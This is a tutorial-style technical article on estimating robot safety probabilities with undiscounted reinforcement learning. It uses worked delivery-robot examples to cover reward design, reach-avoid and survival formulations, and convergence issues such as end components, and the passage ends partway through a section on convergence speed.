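# Learning safety probabilities with reinforcement learning when rewards are sparse and undiscounted

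## Safety probability and how reinforcement learning estimates it

A safety probability is the chance that a controlled system avoids failure over a stated period, from a given state and under a given policy (the rule by which its controller picks actions). The system might be a walking robot, for which failure means falling over, or a drone that must overtake another drone without flying into its airflow. The period can be a fixed number of seconds, the time the system needs to finish a task, or unlimited. Engineers mainly want this probability to help them decide at run time whether the next action should go ahead, and beforehand which of several controllers to trust.

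For a small system with a known model, engineers can compute the safety probability by dividing the states into a grid and solving for every cell. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and engineers can simulate many robots, especially legged ones, without being able to write down usable equations for them. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, needs only data from trial runs. It is usually used to find behaviour that earns a lot of reward, and its standard tools are better suited to that than to estimating a probability.

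### The delivery robot

A two-legged robot is carrying a parcel down a corridor. At each time step it is either steady or wobbling. A steady robot stays steady with probability 0.98, starts to wobble with probability 0.01, and delivers the parcel with probability 0.01. A wobbling robot recovers or falls with probability 0.5 each. How likely is the robot to deliver the parcel before it falls?

A state is a description of the system that includes everything from the past that is relevant to its future. The delivery robot's states are steady, wobbling, delivered and fallen. The last two are terminal states, which end the run. An episode is one run from the start to a terminal state. An action is what the controller does in a state, and a policy assigns actions to states, possibly at random. The robot has one fixed policy, so the probabilities above already account for its controller's actions.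 A transition is a single step and consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

Each transition comes with a number called the reward, which is 1 on the step when the robot delivers and 0 on every other step, including the one when it falls. The value function gives the expected total reward from each state onward. This total is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected value is the probability of success. A method for predicting rewards can therefore estimate a safety probability.

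The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward *k* steps later is multiplied by γ to the power *k*. The identity holds only if γ is 1, which means no discounting.

The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it: the value now equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With γ = 1 and terminal states worth nothing further, the delivery robot has two such equations:

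$$V(\text{steady}) = 0.98\,V(\text{steady}) + 0.01\,V(\text{wobbling}) + 0.01$$

$$V(\text{wobbling}) = 0.5\,V(\text{steady})$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.015 V(steady) = 0.01, so the probability of delivery before a fall is 2/3 from steady and 1/3 from wobbling. We can check this by looking only at how each steady stretch ends, since its length doesn't affect the outcome. Half of the stretches end in delivery and half in a wobble. Half of those wobbles end in a fall, and the rest return the robot to steady. Deliveries are therefore twice as common as falls.

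In reinforcement learning, policy evaluation means working out the value of one fixed policy, while policy optimisation means searching for the policy with the highest value. If the wobbling robot could also crouch, and crouching saved it with probability 0.8, the best policy would crouch at every wobble. The same arithmetic would then give 5/6 from steady and 2/3 from wobbling. These are maximal safety probabilities, the highest that any policy can achieve from each state. The probability for a wobbling robot doubles from the original 1/3 because it depends on the controller as well as the state.

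### Learning the number from experience

The hand solution used the numbers 0.98 and 0.01. An engineer with only a simulator doesn't know these numbers and has to estimate the value function from transitions as they occur.

Temporal-difference learning does this one transition at a time. After each step it forms a target, the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards it:

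$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here *s* is the state, *s′* the next state, *r* the reward and α the step size. The procedure is called bootstrapping because the target contains an estimate that is still being trained. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule without a discount for robots. Its target is 0 in a failure state, 1 in a goal state and the estimate for the next state everywhere else.

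The delivery robot starts with a guess of 0.5 for each state and a step size of 0.1. Four transitions then have the following effects, in order.

| Transition | Target | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady to steady | 0.5 | steady: 0.5 | steady: 0.5 |
| steady to delivered | 1 | steady: 0.5 | steady: 0.55 |
| steady to wobbling (next episode) | 0.5 | steady: 0.55 | steady: 0.545 |
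| wobbling to fallen | 0 | wobbling: 0.5 | wobbling: 0.45 |

The transition in the first row is by far the most common, and it doesn't change either estimate. The fall in the last row lowers only the estimate for wobbling. The estimate for steady won't change until the robot next starts to wobble, when the target will be 0.45 and the estimate will drop from 0.545 to about 0.536. Each visit carries information about the outcome back by one state. With enough visits, and a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates for steady and wobbling settle at 2/3 and 1/3, respectively.

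Q-learning extends the idea to policy optimisation. It keeps a value for each state-action pair, and its target uses the best action available in the next state, even if the robot took a different one. It can therefore learn about the best policy from data that a more exploratory policy produced. With a table of values, it converges if every pair continues to be visited and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. In the crouching variant, the values would converge to 2/3 for crouching in a wobble and 5/12 for walking on.

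A table of estimates doesn't work for a real robot, because the robot's state is a list of positions and velocities that never repeats exactly. A neural value function replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the estimate. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. Adjusting the network for one state also changes its estimates for similar states, which lets it handle states it hasn't seen but also causes errors. A plain network can output numbers outside the range from 0 to 1, so some designs add a final function that keeps the output within it.

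A replay buffer is a store of past transitions from which the training program draws random batches. The program can reuse each transition many times, and random sampling avoids batches of near-identical consecutive transitions. Reuse is especially useful for learning about safety, since a recorded fall may be expensive to repeat.

With bootstrapping, every update to the network also changes the targets it is trained on. Target networks address this by computing the targets with a second copy of the network that is updated only occasionally or very slowly. Fontanari and colleagues blend about a thousandth of the current network into the copy after each training step, and report steadier learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies target networks as a heuristic and includes a well-known seven-state example in which bootstrapping from another policy's data makes the estimates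 diverge to infinity, although the correct value is zero in every state.

### What the number is for

The most direct use of the estimate is in a monitor that hands control to something safer when the estimate drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor would let the delivery robot continue while it is steady and intervene at the first wobble.

Fontanari and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to travel six metres under random disturbances. A fast policy controlled the robot while a monitor estimated the probability that the robot would succeed if a more cautious policy took over at the next step. Whenever that estimate fell below 0.99, the cautious policy took control. At the noise level used in training, the fast policy alone succeeded in an average of 90.8 runs out of 100, compared with 97.2 with the monitor. Under stronger noise, the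 averages were 83.1 and 91.0. These averages cover 11 random seeds, and results varied considerably between seeds. Even with the monitor, the averages were below the 99 that the threshold suggests, so a threshold on an estimated probability does not guarantee that success rate. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the fast policy taking the robot into states that were rare in the training data.

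Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, apply the threshold to each proposed action. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the probability of future failure, or of avoiding it, and is used to restrict a policy. Theirs estimates the probability of avoiding failure after the action that the task policy proposes. If this probability is below 1 − δ, for some small δ, a second policy trained only for safety chooses the action instead. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, violations stayed near zero, while a baseline with no safety mechanism violated the limit heavily. The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference was due to the override, because the same critic also constrained the task policy during training.

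The other use of the safety probability is to compare controllers. *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) compares a conventional controller with one trained to maximise the safety probability, on a two-variable system that drifts away from its balance point. In simulations from a range of starting states, the trained controller had the higher safety probability. The choice of controller also matters for the trigger, because a monitor that relies on the safety probability of a mediocre controller will forbid actions after which a better one could have kept the system safe. A better backup therefore widens the range of states in which the system may operate.

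### Probability or worst case

Much of the robotics literature uses an older method, worst-case reachability, which classifies each state as either safe or unsafe. A state is unsafe if some allowed sequence of disturbances would make the system fail. If the allowed disturbances include a nudge that starts a wobble and another that topples a wobbling robot, the delivery robot is unsafe whether it is steady or wobbling, even if wobbles occur only once in a million steps.

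Worst-case analysis does not require knowing how likely each disturbance is, and a state that passes is safe even if an opponent chooses the disturbances. A safety probability, by contrast, becomes less reliable the more the disturbances in use differ from those in training. But worst-case analysis requires a limit on the size of disturbances, and the usual Gaussian model of noise has none. When the noise is random, worst-case analysis can also be far too pessimistic to be useful.

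Fontanari and colleagues show how pessimistic worst-case analysis can be, using a system whose state is a single number. Left alone, the number drifts away from zero. The controller can push it by at most 0.01 per step, and a random disturbance, typically about as strong as the controller, can occasionally push four times as hard. The task is to bring the number into the band between −2 and −1 without overshooting. If the disturbance pushes the wrong way at full strength on every step, the number can never enter the band from outside, so the worst-case method marks every state outside the band as a failure. Under the actual random disturbance, the number reaches the band with high probability from a large part of the range.

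They also compared the two approaches on Hopper and on a simulated drone race, counting a state as good if at least 99% of runs from it succeed. The probabilistic estimate raised fewer false alarms in both. This is unsurprising, because the criterion was itself a probability, and some of the states that the worst-case method flagged could fail under the worst allowed disturbance. An exact worst-case analysis would never miss a bad state, because a state that survives every allowed disturbance succeeds every time. Yet the learned worst-case method missed more bad states than the probabilistic one in the drone race, and its median miss rate on Hopper was about four percentage points higher. For Hopper, the researchers suspect that the learned adversary never found the worst disturbances. A network trained to estimate worst-case safety therefore lacks the guarantee of an exact analysis, and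 the choice between the two approaches is less one-sided in practice than in theory.

### Two difficulties

Two problems complicate the seemingly simple method of giving a reward of 1 for success, setting the discount factor to 1, and running a standard algorithm.

The first difficulty is that the signal is a single 0 or 1 that arrives late. An episode of the delivery robot lasts 67 steps on average, and a reward of 1 occurs about once in a hundred steps. All other rewards are 0, and most of them give the learner no information about whether the episode is going well. If the learner must also find a good policy, it may see too few successes to improve. Hoshino and Nakahira gave the 0-or-1 reward to a deep Q-network, the standard combination of Q-learning with a neural network, a replay buffer and a target network. It often failed to find a safe policy, even though the system had only two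 variables and five possible actions.

The second problem is the discount factor, γ. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a value below 1 helps in two ways. First, when the program updates all states in rounds from a known model, each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value. With γ = 0.9, at most 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds, but with γ = 1 the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. Second, a discount favors shorter routes to a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three squares in a column and a reward at the bottom. Without a discount, going up and going down from the middle square are worth the same, because the agent can eventually reach the reward either way. With a discount factor of 0.9, going down is worth more.

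Discounting favours speed, which is an error when estimating a safety probability. At γ = 0.99, the value of a steady delivery robot is 0.40, although its chance of delivery is 2/3. If the robot moves at half the pace, so that at each step it stays steady with probability 0.99 and wobbles or delivers with probability 0.005 each, its chance of delivery is still exactly 2/3, but its discounted value drops to 0.29. A threshold on the discounted value would therefore penalise the robot for being slow.

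Researchers differ on whether to use a discount when learning safety probabilities. Li and colleagues define safety without a discount, note that applying the resulting equation is not generally guaranteed to shrink errors, and train their critic on a discounted substitute. Fontanari and colleagues leave the discount out and assume that every run eventually ends in success or failure.

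## Choosing the probability to learn and writing it as a reward

The figure of 2/3 for the delivery robot is the chance that it delivers its parcel before it falls. Its owner might instead want to know the chance that it is still upright after 100 steps, or that it never falls. These probabilities can differ a lot, and learning each one requires a different reward. The chance of never falling is often 0, however good the controller is.

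### Survival, perpetual safety and reach-avoid

Write $X_k$ for the state at step *k*, *C* for the safe set (every state that doesn't count as a failure) and π for the policy. Survival for a horizon of *N* steps means staying in the safe set up to and including step *N*:

$$\Psi^\pi_N(x) = \mathbb{P}\,[\,X_k \in C \text{ for } k = 0, 1, \dots, N \mid X_0 = x, \pi\,]$$

Perpetual safety is the same thing without an end:

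$$\Psi^\pi_\infty(x) = \mathbb{P}\,[\,X_k \in C \text{ for all } k \ge 0 \mid X_0 = x, \pi\,]$$

The reach-avoid probability also needs a target set, which for the delivery robot is the delivered state. If $\tau_T$ and $\tau_F$ are the times at which the system first enters the target set *T* and the failure set *F*, it is

$$R^\pi(x) = \mathbb{P}\,[\,\tau_T < \tau_F \mid X_0 = x, \pi\,]$$

Each also has a maximal version.

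An example without the parcel, where the robot only patrols the corridor, shows how much they can differ. A steady robot now stays steady with probability 0.99 and starts to wobble with probability 0.01. A wobbling one recovers or falls as before.

| Starting from steady | Delivery robot | Patrolling robot |
|---|---|---|
| Survives 100 steps | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Never falls | 0.67 | 0 |
| Delivers before falling | 0.67 | no target |
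| Delivers within 100 steps, without falling | 0.52 | no target |

The patrolling robot keeps wobbling, and half of its wobbles end in a fall, so it is certain to fall eventually. Its probability of staying safe forever is therefore 0 whether it is steady or wobbling, which is useless to a monitor that needs to tell the two states apart. The probability of surviving 100 steps does differ between them, at 0.61 from steady and 0.31 from wobbling.

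For the delivery robot, perpetual safety equals the reach-avoid probability, because a robot that has delivered stays safe forever. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) observe in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that, in general, perpetual safety is the probability of reaching, without failing first, a region of the safe set that the system never leaves, and is 0 if there is no such region. It is usually 0 under Gaussian noise, which can produce a push of any size. In one of their examples, a single number starts within 0.25 of zero, moves at each step by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 0.1, and fails if it leaves the range from −1 to 1. It survives ten steps with probability at least 0.82, but its perpetual safety is 0.

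Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a precise version for continuous dynamics, a bounded safe set and bounded random disturbances. The probability of staying safe forever is above 0 from at least one state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, meaning a set of states that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of. This is a worst-case condition of the kind described in the previous section. The probabilistic approach therefore still depends on worst-case analysis over unlimited time, because if no region meets this condition, the probability to be learned is 0 from every state.

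The bound on the safe set matters, although Laurenti and Lahijanian's remark doesn't include one. A gambler who wins a dollar with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4 on each bet can go broke from any fortune. Yet a gambler who starts with one dollar has a 1/3 chance of never going broke, because the fortune tends to grow without limit. Robots rarely have an unbounded safe set.

Survival over a finite horizon suits systems that have no natural finishing point. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) uses it for a heating system that can warm only one room at a time and has to keep every room within a temperature range. The model has Gaussian noise, so every strategy eventually lets some room out of range, but some strategies are much more likely than others to keep every room in range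 over a fixed period.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the horizon. A car that will hit a wall in five seconds has a two-second survival probability of 1, even if it can no longer stop. The horizon must be at least as long as the longest time a bad decision can take to cause a failure. If a monitor looks 100 steps ahead at every step, a reading of 0.99 applies only to the next 100 steps. If the reading stays at 0.99 over a long mission, the system faces another 1% risk of failure in every further 100 steps.

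Learning a reach-avoid probability doesn't require choosing a time horizon, and both reaching the target and failing provide information. Fontanari and colleagues recommend a target set even to engineers who care mainly about avoiding failure, and support this with a Hopper test in which they left the target out. They argue that without a target, the probability of eventual failure may be 1 over much of the state space. A failure probability also can't distinguish a state from which the robot can finish its task from one in which it merely never fails.

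### Turning a product into a sum

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, whereas survival is naturally a product. Let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be an indicator, which equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A run survives only if every one of its indicators is 1, so

$$\Psi^\pi_N(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\prod_{k=0}^{N} \mathbb{1}[X_k \in C]\;\Big|\; X_0 = x, \pi\right]$$

Abate and colleagues worked with this product directly, using a known model. Anyone who wants to use a standard learning algorithm needs a sum.

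Taking logarithms is the usual way to get one, and Hoshino and Nakahira explain why it fails here. The logarithm of the survival probability is

$$\log \Psi^\pi_N(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \log \mathbb{P}\,[\,X_k \in C \mid X_0, \dots, X_{k-1} \in C\,]$$

where every probability is for runs that start at *x*. Each term is the chance of being safe at step *k* for a run that has been safe until then. It depends on where the run started and what may have happened since, while a reward may depend only on the current state. The patrolling robot runs into this at step 1. If it started steady, it can't have fallen yet, and the term is log 1 = 0. If it started wobbling, the term is log 0.5, or about −0.69. In both cases the robot may be steady at step 1, and no single reward for being steady can equal both 0 and −0.69.

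Attaching the reward to the previous state doesn't help. Suppose the robot receives 0 for each step it begins steady and −0.69 for each step it begins wobbling. Over two steps starting from steady, the expected total corresponds to a survival probability of 0.993, but the true value is 0.995, because averaging logarithms gives a different result from taking the logarithm of the average. The robot would also need to know the chance of falling from a wobble, which it is supposed to be learning.

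A more cumbersome option is to include the whole history in the state, which then grows at every step. Hoshino and Nakahira add just one number, the time remaining. In steps, the new state is $S_k = (h_k, X_k)$, where the clock $h_k$ starts at *N* and falls by 1 per step. They also make failure absorbing: once the system fails, it stays in that state. The same happens once the clock has run below zero. The reward is

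$$r(S_k) = \mathbb{1}[h_k = 0]\;\mathbb{1}[X_k \in C]$$

so the program gives a reward of 1 if the system is still safe when its time is up, and 0 at every other moment. The claim is that the expected undiscounted total of these rewards is exactly the survival probability.

The proof compares the total reward with the product of indicators on each run. If a run stays safe through step *N*, it collects a single reward of 1, because the clock is zero only at step *N*. If a run first fails at step *m*, with *m* no greater than *N*, its rewards are 0 before step *m* because the clock is still above zero, and 0 from then on because the system stays in a failure state. The total reward therefore equals the product of indicators on every run, so the two have the same expected value. This holds for every policy, so a policy that maximises the expected total reward also maximises the survival probability.

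The reward's second indicator is easy to overlook. *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (Hoshino, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same conversion to train a simulated car, but its reward checks only whether time has run out. As written, the sum includes the step on which the car enters a failure state, so a crash on the last step counts as a success. The error is small when the horizon is long (for the patrolling robot, 0.613 instead of 0.610), but the extra check is easy to add.

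A reach-avoid probability needs no clock. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, extended the earlier stochastic work to reach-avoid problems, and Hoshino and Nakahira credit them with the idea of a sum of products. For reach-avoid the sum is

$$R^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{1}[X_k \in T] \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \mathbb{1}[X_j \notin T \cup F]\;\Big|\; X_0 = x, \pi\right]$$

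In any run, only the term for the step at which the system first reaches the target can be 1. If reaching the target and failing both end the episode, the only reward needed is 1 for reaching the target, as with the delivery robot. Survival is a special case in which the target is to still be safe when time runs out.

Designers may have to add more than time to the state. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) deal with safety rules that depend on the past, such as a rule that a robot must not enter a ward after visiting the waste room unless it has been cleaned in between. They add a component to the state that records how far the run has progressed towards breaking the rule. Breaking the rule then means entering an unsafe state, so the formulas above apply unchanged. Li and colleagues include the robot's current belief about its task in the state, because the robot doesn't know at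 the start which of several tasks it faces.

### The same probability as a recursion

With the clock in the state, the Bellman equation for survival is

$$V(h, x) = \mathbb{1}[x \in C]\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(h-1, X') \mid x, \pi\,], \qquad V(0, x) = \mathbb{1}[x \in C]$$

where *X′* is the next state. The safety indicator multiplies the next value, where an ordinary Bellman equation would add a reward. Abate and colleagues derived this recursion from the product. For the patrolling robot, the values with no steps left are 1 from both steady and wobbling. With one step left they are 1 and 0.5, and with two steps left 0.995 and 0.5. Continuing in this way gives 0.96 and 0.48 with ten steps left, and 0.61 and 0.31 with a hundred. A single learned function thus covers every horizon up to the longest one in training.

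The recursion for the maximal survival probability uses the best action at each step. Abate and colleagues prove that always choosing this action gives a maximally safe policy, and that such a policy always exists if the number of actions is finite. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that, under mild conditions, no policy that randomises or remembers earlier states can be safer.

The best action can still depend on the time remaining. Suppose a wobbling robot on patrol can crouch, which again saves it with probability 0.8, or cling to the wall, which leaves it wobbling with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a fall. Clinging is better with one step left, 0.9 against 0.8, and slightly better with two, 0.81 against 0.80. With three steps left, crouching is better, 0.80 against 0.73, because clinging leaves the robot wobbling and at risk of falling later. A policy that doesn't take the time remaining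 as an input would get some of these cases wrong.

Perpetual safety has no clock, and its recursion is simply

$$V(x) = \mathbb{1}[x \in C]\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(X') \mid x, \pi\,]$$

Setting *V* to 0 everywhere satisfies this equation, whatever the true probability is. Whether other solutions exist depends on whether there are sets that the system never leaves, which Tkachev and Abate study in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*.

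### Counting violations by mistake

With a penalty of 1 for every unsafe step, the expected total penalty equals the probability of failure only if the first failure ends the episode.

Suppose the patrolling robot stays on the floor after a fall and the simulation continues. Over 100 steps, the expected total cost is about 21, while the probability of a fall is 0.39. The total is the average number of steps the robot spends on the floor, and it grows without limit as the horizon gets longer.

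The mistake is harder to spot if the simulator puts the robot back on its feet after each fall. The expected total is then the expected number of falls. Over 100 steps it is 0.49, which looks like a plausible probability, but it passes 1 after about 200 steps. When failures are very rare, the expected number of falls is close to the probability of falling, so a designer can test the code on a safe system and see nothing wrong.

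Abate and colleagues give the correct expression, which uses the largest of the unsafe indicators rather than their sum:

$$1 - \Psi^\pi_N(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\max_{0 \le k \le N} \mathbb{1}[X_k \notin C]\;\Big|\; X_0 = x, \pi\right]$$

The maximum is 1 whether a run has one violation or fifty. In the matching recursion, the probability of failure is 1 in an unsafe state, whatever happens next, and in a safe state it is the expected value at the next step. Ending the episode at the first failure has the same effect. Goodall and Belardinelli instead keep a cost of 1 for each step into an unsafe state and combine it with a special form of discounting, under which a failing run has the same cost however late it fails.

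Expected cost is a poor substitute for a safety probability, though it is a legitimate quantity to limit, as many safe reinforcement learning methods do. If each step spent stumbling or on the floor has a cost of 1, a robot that stumbles for one step in every run has an expected cost of 1. So does a robot that falls in one run out of a hundred and then spends 100 steps on the floor. Yet their safety probabilities are 0 and 0.99. Li and colleagues raise a related objection, that a limit on the average lets the agent violate the safety requirement in particular states.

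### Policies that are safe because they do nothing

Training a policy only to stay safe doesn't reward it for doing anything useful. If the patrolling robot could stand still without ever wobbling, its maximal survival probability would be 1 for every horizon, and the learner would find a policy of standing still.

In one of Hoshino and colleagues' tasks, a car has to stay within a metre of the centre of its lane for up to five seconds. A parked car does this perfectly, so they limited the throttle to between 0.6 and 1.0 of its full range. This gets the car moving, but the result is then the highest safety probability only among policies that keep the throttle at 60% or more. A driver who is free to slow down could do better.

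A cleaner remedy is to build progress into the definition of success. The designer can count a speed below some minimum as a failure, or learn a reach-avoid probability, for which standing still scores 0 because it never reaches the target. Reach-avoid alone does not account for speed. If speed matters, the state must include a clock again and a missed deadline must count as a failure, which changes the delivery robot's probability from 0.67 to 0.52.

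None of this may be a problem for a backup controller whose only job is to take over in an emergency. Such a controller should often come to a halt, and the useful question is whether it can still halt safely from the current state.

### Which probability to learn

If the task has a recognisable end, the reach-avoid probability is the one to learn. The episode ends on either success or failure, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If there is a deadline, the state also includes a clock.

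For a system meant to run indefinitely, the probability to learn is that of surviving over a horizon long enough for the consequences of bad decisions to appear. The state includes the remaining time, the episode ends at the first failure, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the time runs out without a failure.

Perpetual safety is worth learning only if the system has a region it can never leave, such as a docking station or a stable resting posture. It is then usually easier to make that region the target and learn the reach-avoid probability. Wu and colleagues split the problem similarly. They first compute the invariant region, then bound the probability of reaching it safely.

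Two checks before training catch most mistakes. The rewards in every possible run should add up to exactly 0 or 1, and a policy that does nothing should not get a perfect score unless doing nothing is acceptable.

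## What happens to convergence when the discount is removed

People tend to say that a value function trained without a discount factor "diverged" whether its estimates settled on a wrong answer, approached the right answer too slowly to be useful, or grew without limit. Removing the discount makes it possible to settle on a wrong answer and can slow learning. It has very little to do with unlimited growth, which a discount factor of 0.99 doesn't prevent either.

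### Settling on the wrong answer

Give the delivery robot one more action. When steady, it can now wait, which keeps it steady with certainty. Waiting never delivers the parcel, so the highest achievable probability of delivery is still 2/3. But the Bellman equation for a steady robot now takes the better of two actions, waiting and walking:

$$V(\text{steady}) = \max\{\,V(\text{steady}),\;\; 0.98\,V(\text{steady}) + 0.01\,V(\text{wobbling}) + 0.01\,\}$$

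The value of wobbling is still half the value of steady, so walking is worth 0.985 V(steady) + 0.01. This is at most V(steady) whenever V(steady) is at least 2/3, so every number from 2/3 to 1 solves the equation.

With a discount factor γ below 1, waiting would be worth γ V(steady), and any overestimate would shrink at each update. The update would be a contraction, meaning that it would shrink the distance between any two tables of estimates by a fixed factor, so there would be only one solution. Without the discount, the update never increases the largest difference between two tables, but it doesn't always reduce it. For example, a table that gives the steady robot 0.8 and a table that gives it 0.9 stay 0.1 apart after every update.

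The table below shows where the estimate for steady settles when a program knows the model, updates every state once per round, and starts all states that haven't ended the run at the same value. The last column is for the perpetual safety of the patrolling robot, which can also wait. Waiting forever is perfectly safe, so the correct value in that column is 1.

| Starting value | Delivery before a fall | Perpetual safety on patrol |
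|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer | 0.67 | 1 |

The two problems need opposite starting values because their answers lie at opposite ends of the set of solutions. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) defines a least solution as one that is no larger than any other in any state, and a greatest solution as one that is no smaller. The probability of delivery is the least solution, so the table starts at 0. After *N* rounds it holds the highest probability of delivering within *N* steps, which rises towards the answer as *N* grows. Perpetual safety is the greatest solution, so the table starts at 1. After *N* rounds it holds the highest probability of surviving *N* steps, which falls towards the answer. A designer who wants to start at 0 in both cases can learn the lowest probability of failure and subtract it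 from 1 to get the maximal perpetual safety.

Starting the estimates at the correct end of their range is enough when the program knows the model exactly, but not when it learns from samples, because a run of lucky transitions can later lift an estimate above the true value. In Q-learning, the target for waiting is the larger of the estimates for waiting and walking. This target is never below the current estimate for waiting, so that estimate can rise but can't fall. If a few early deliveries push the estimate for walking to 0.9 and the estimate for waiting follows, the estimate for waiting stays at 0.9 even after the one for walking settles at 0.8965 with more data. The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, then waits forever, so its real chance of delivery is 0 although its estimated chance is 90%.

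*Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (Baldan, Gurke and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with two states that lead to each other. The best payoff available from either state is 2, but if early data produce an estimate of 3 for both, each estimate keeps the other too high, and better data never lower them.

Even exact values don't fully solve the problem. Waiting and walking are both worth 2/3 to a steady robot, since a robot that waits now can still walk later, so a policy that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never delivers. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, give a similar example and conclude that Q-learning may fail to produce the best policy even when its values are nearly right.

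Lee and Ryu study policy gradient methods, an alternative that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. These methods usually give every action some probability above 0, which avoids the tie. A robot that walks even once in a thousand steps still delivers with probability 2/3. Lee and Ryu prove that such methods converge without a discount when the program stores a separate probability for each action in each state. They are interested partly because large language models are commonly trained with no discount and one reward at the end of each response.

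However, they also show that without a discount the value can jump as the policy changes. The patrolling robot has a perpetual safety of 1 if it always waits and 0 if it walks with any probability above 0. A policy gradient method that keeps every action probability above 0 therefore computes a value of 0 for every policy it tries, so it has no gradient to follow towards waiting. Lee and Ryu prove that no such jump occurs at the best policy if all rewards are 0 or more. That favours rewarding success over penalising failure, at least when time is unlimited.

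### Removing end components

The wait action is a problem because it creates an end component, a set of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever. Formally, no action in the set can lead out of it, and the actions must connect every state in the set to every other. Here the set consists of the steady state and the wait action. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) states the general rule that if there are no end components apart from the terminal states, the Bellman equation for reaching a target has one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting table.

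For a fixed policy, the corresponding condition is that every run eventually ends, which Fontanari and colleagues assume. If runs enter a region and never leave it, the known values of success and failure can't propagate back into that region, so they don't determine the estimates there.

If the model is known, a program computing the highest probability of reaching a target can find the end components and collapse each one into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. This doesn't change the answer, because an agent inside an end component can reach any of its states with certainty before leaving, so all of them are equally good. If no action leads out, the agent can never reach the target and the value is 0. For the delivery robot, collapsing deletes the wait action, so the equation again has only one solution.

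For the lowest probability of failure, the program instead gives a whole end component made up of safe states a failure probability of 0, because an agent that reaches it can stay there and never fail.

Collapsing end components requires knowing which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. A learner with only a simulator can't be sure it has seen every possible transition. If waiting topples the robot once in a million steps, even a large sample may contain no falls, and waiting will look like an end component. Because it isn't one, the equation has only one solution, but a table that starts at 1 still takes about 400,000 rounds to come down to 2/3.

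Adding the remaining time to the state, as Hoshino and Nakahira do, removes end components without any such analysis. The remaining time falls at every step, so no state can recur. A robot that waits with 50 steps left is steady with 49 steps left, and its chance of delivering on time is lower. The starting values no longer matter, because each round extends the exact values by one time step, beginning from the states with no time left. With a known model and a horizon of *N* steps, *N* + 1 rounds give the exact answer. This requires a table about *N* times as large, or one more input for a neural network.

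A designer who wants perpetual safety cannot remove every end component, because the system needs a region to stay in. Making that region the target, as recommended in the previous section, also helps with convergence, because reaching it ends the run with a known value of 1.

When the solution is unique, a program can also bound its remaining error by updating two tables, one starting from 0 and the other from 1. The answer always lies between them. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) implements this method, after first processing the model so that the least and greatest solutions coincide. For the original delivery robot, the two estimates for steady are 0.011 apart after 300 rounds. With the wait action, the lower estimate approaches 2/3 and the upper one stays at 1, so the gap never falls below 1/3.

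### How fast the estimates converge

If there are no end components, the right answer is the only answer, but learning may still take a long time to find it. The discount factor used to set the speed: each round multiplied the largest error by at most γ. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, show what takes its place. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a system of states, actions and transition probabilities like the robot's, and a MEC is an end component that isn't part of a larger one.)

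The algorithm Quasar is Q-learning without the discount. It fixes the value of every target state at 1 and of every other terminal state at 0, and starts all other values at 0. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random.

The proof of convergence without a discount starts from the absence of end components. If some policy could avoid terminal states forever, its run would eventually stay within a set of states that it keeps revisiting, and that set would be an end component. So from any state and under any policy, a run has a probability of at least *p* > 0 of ending within *n* steps, where *n* is the number of non-terminal states. The chance that it is still going after *kn* steps is at most (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially in *k*, so the expected length of a run is finite.

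Let *T*(*s*) be the longest expected time to termination from state *s* under any policy. For the original delivery robot there is only one policy, so

$$T(\text{steady}) = 1 + 0.98\,T(\text{steady}) + 0.01\,T(\text{wobbling}), \qquad T(\text{wobbling}) = 1 + 0.5\,T(\text{steady})$$

which gives 67.3 steps from steady and 34.7 from wobbling.

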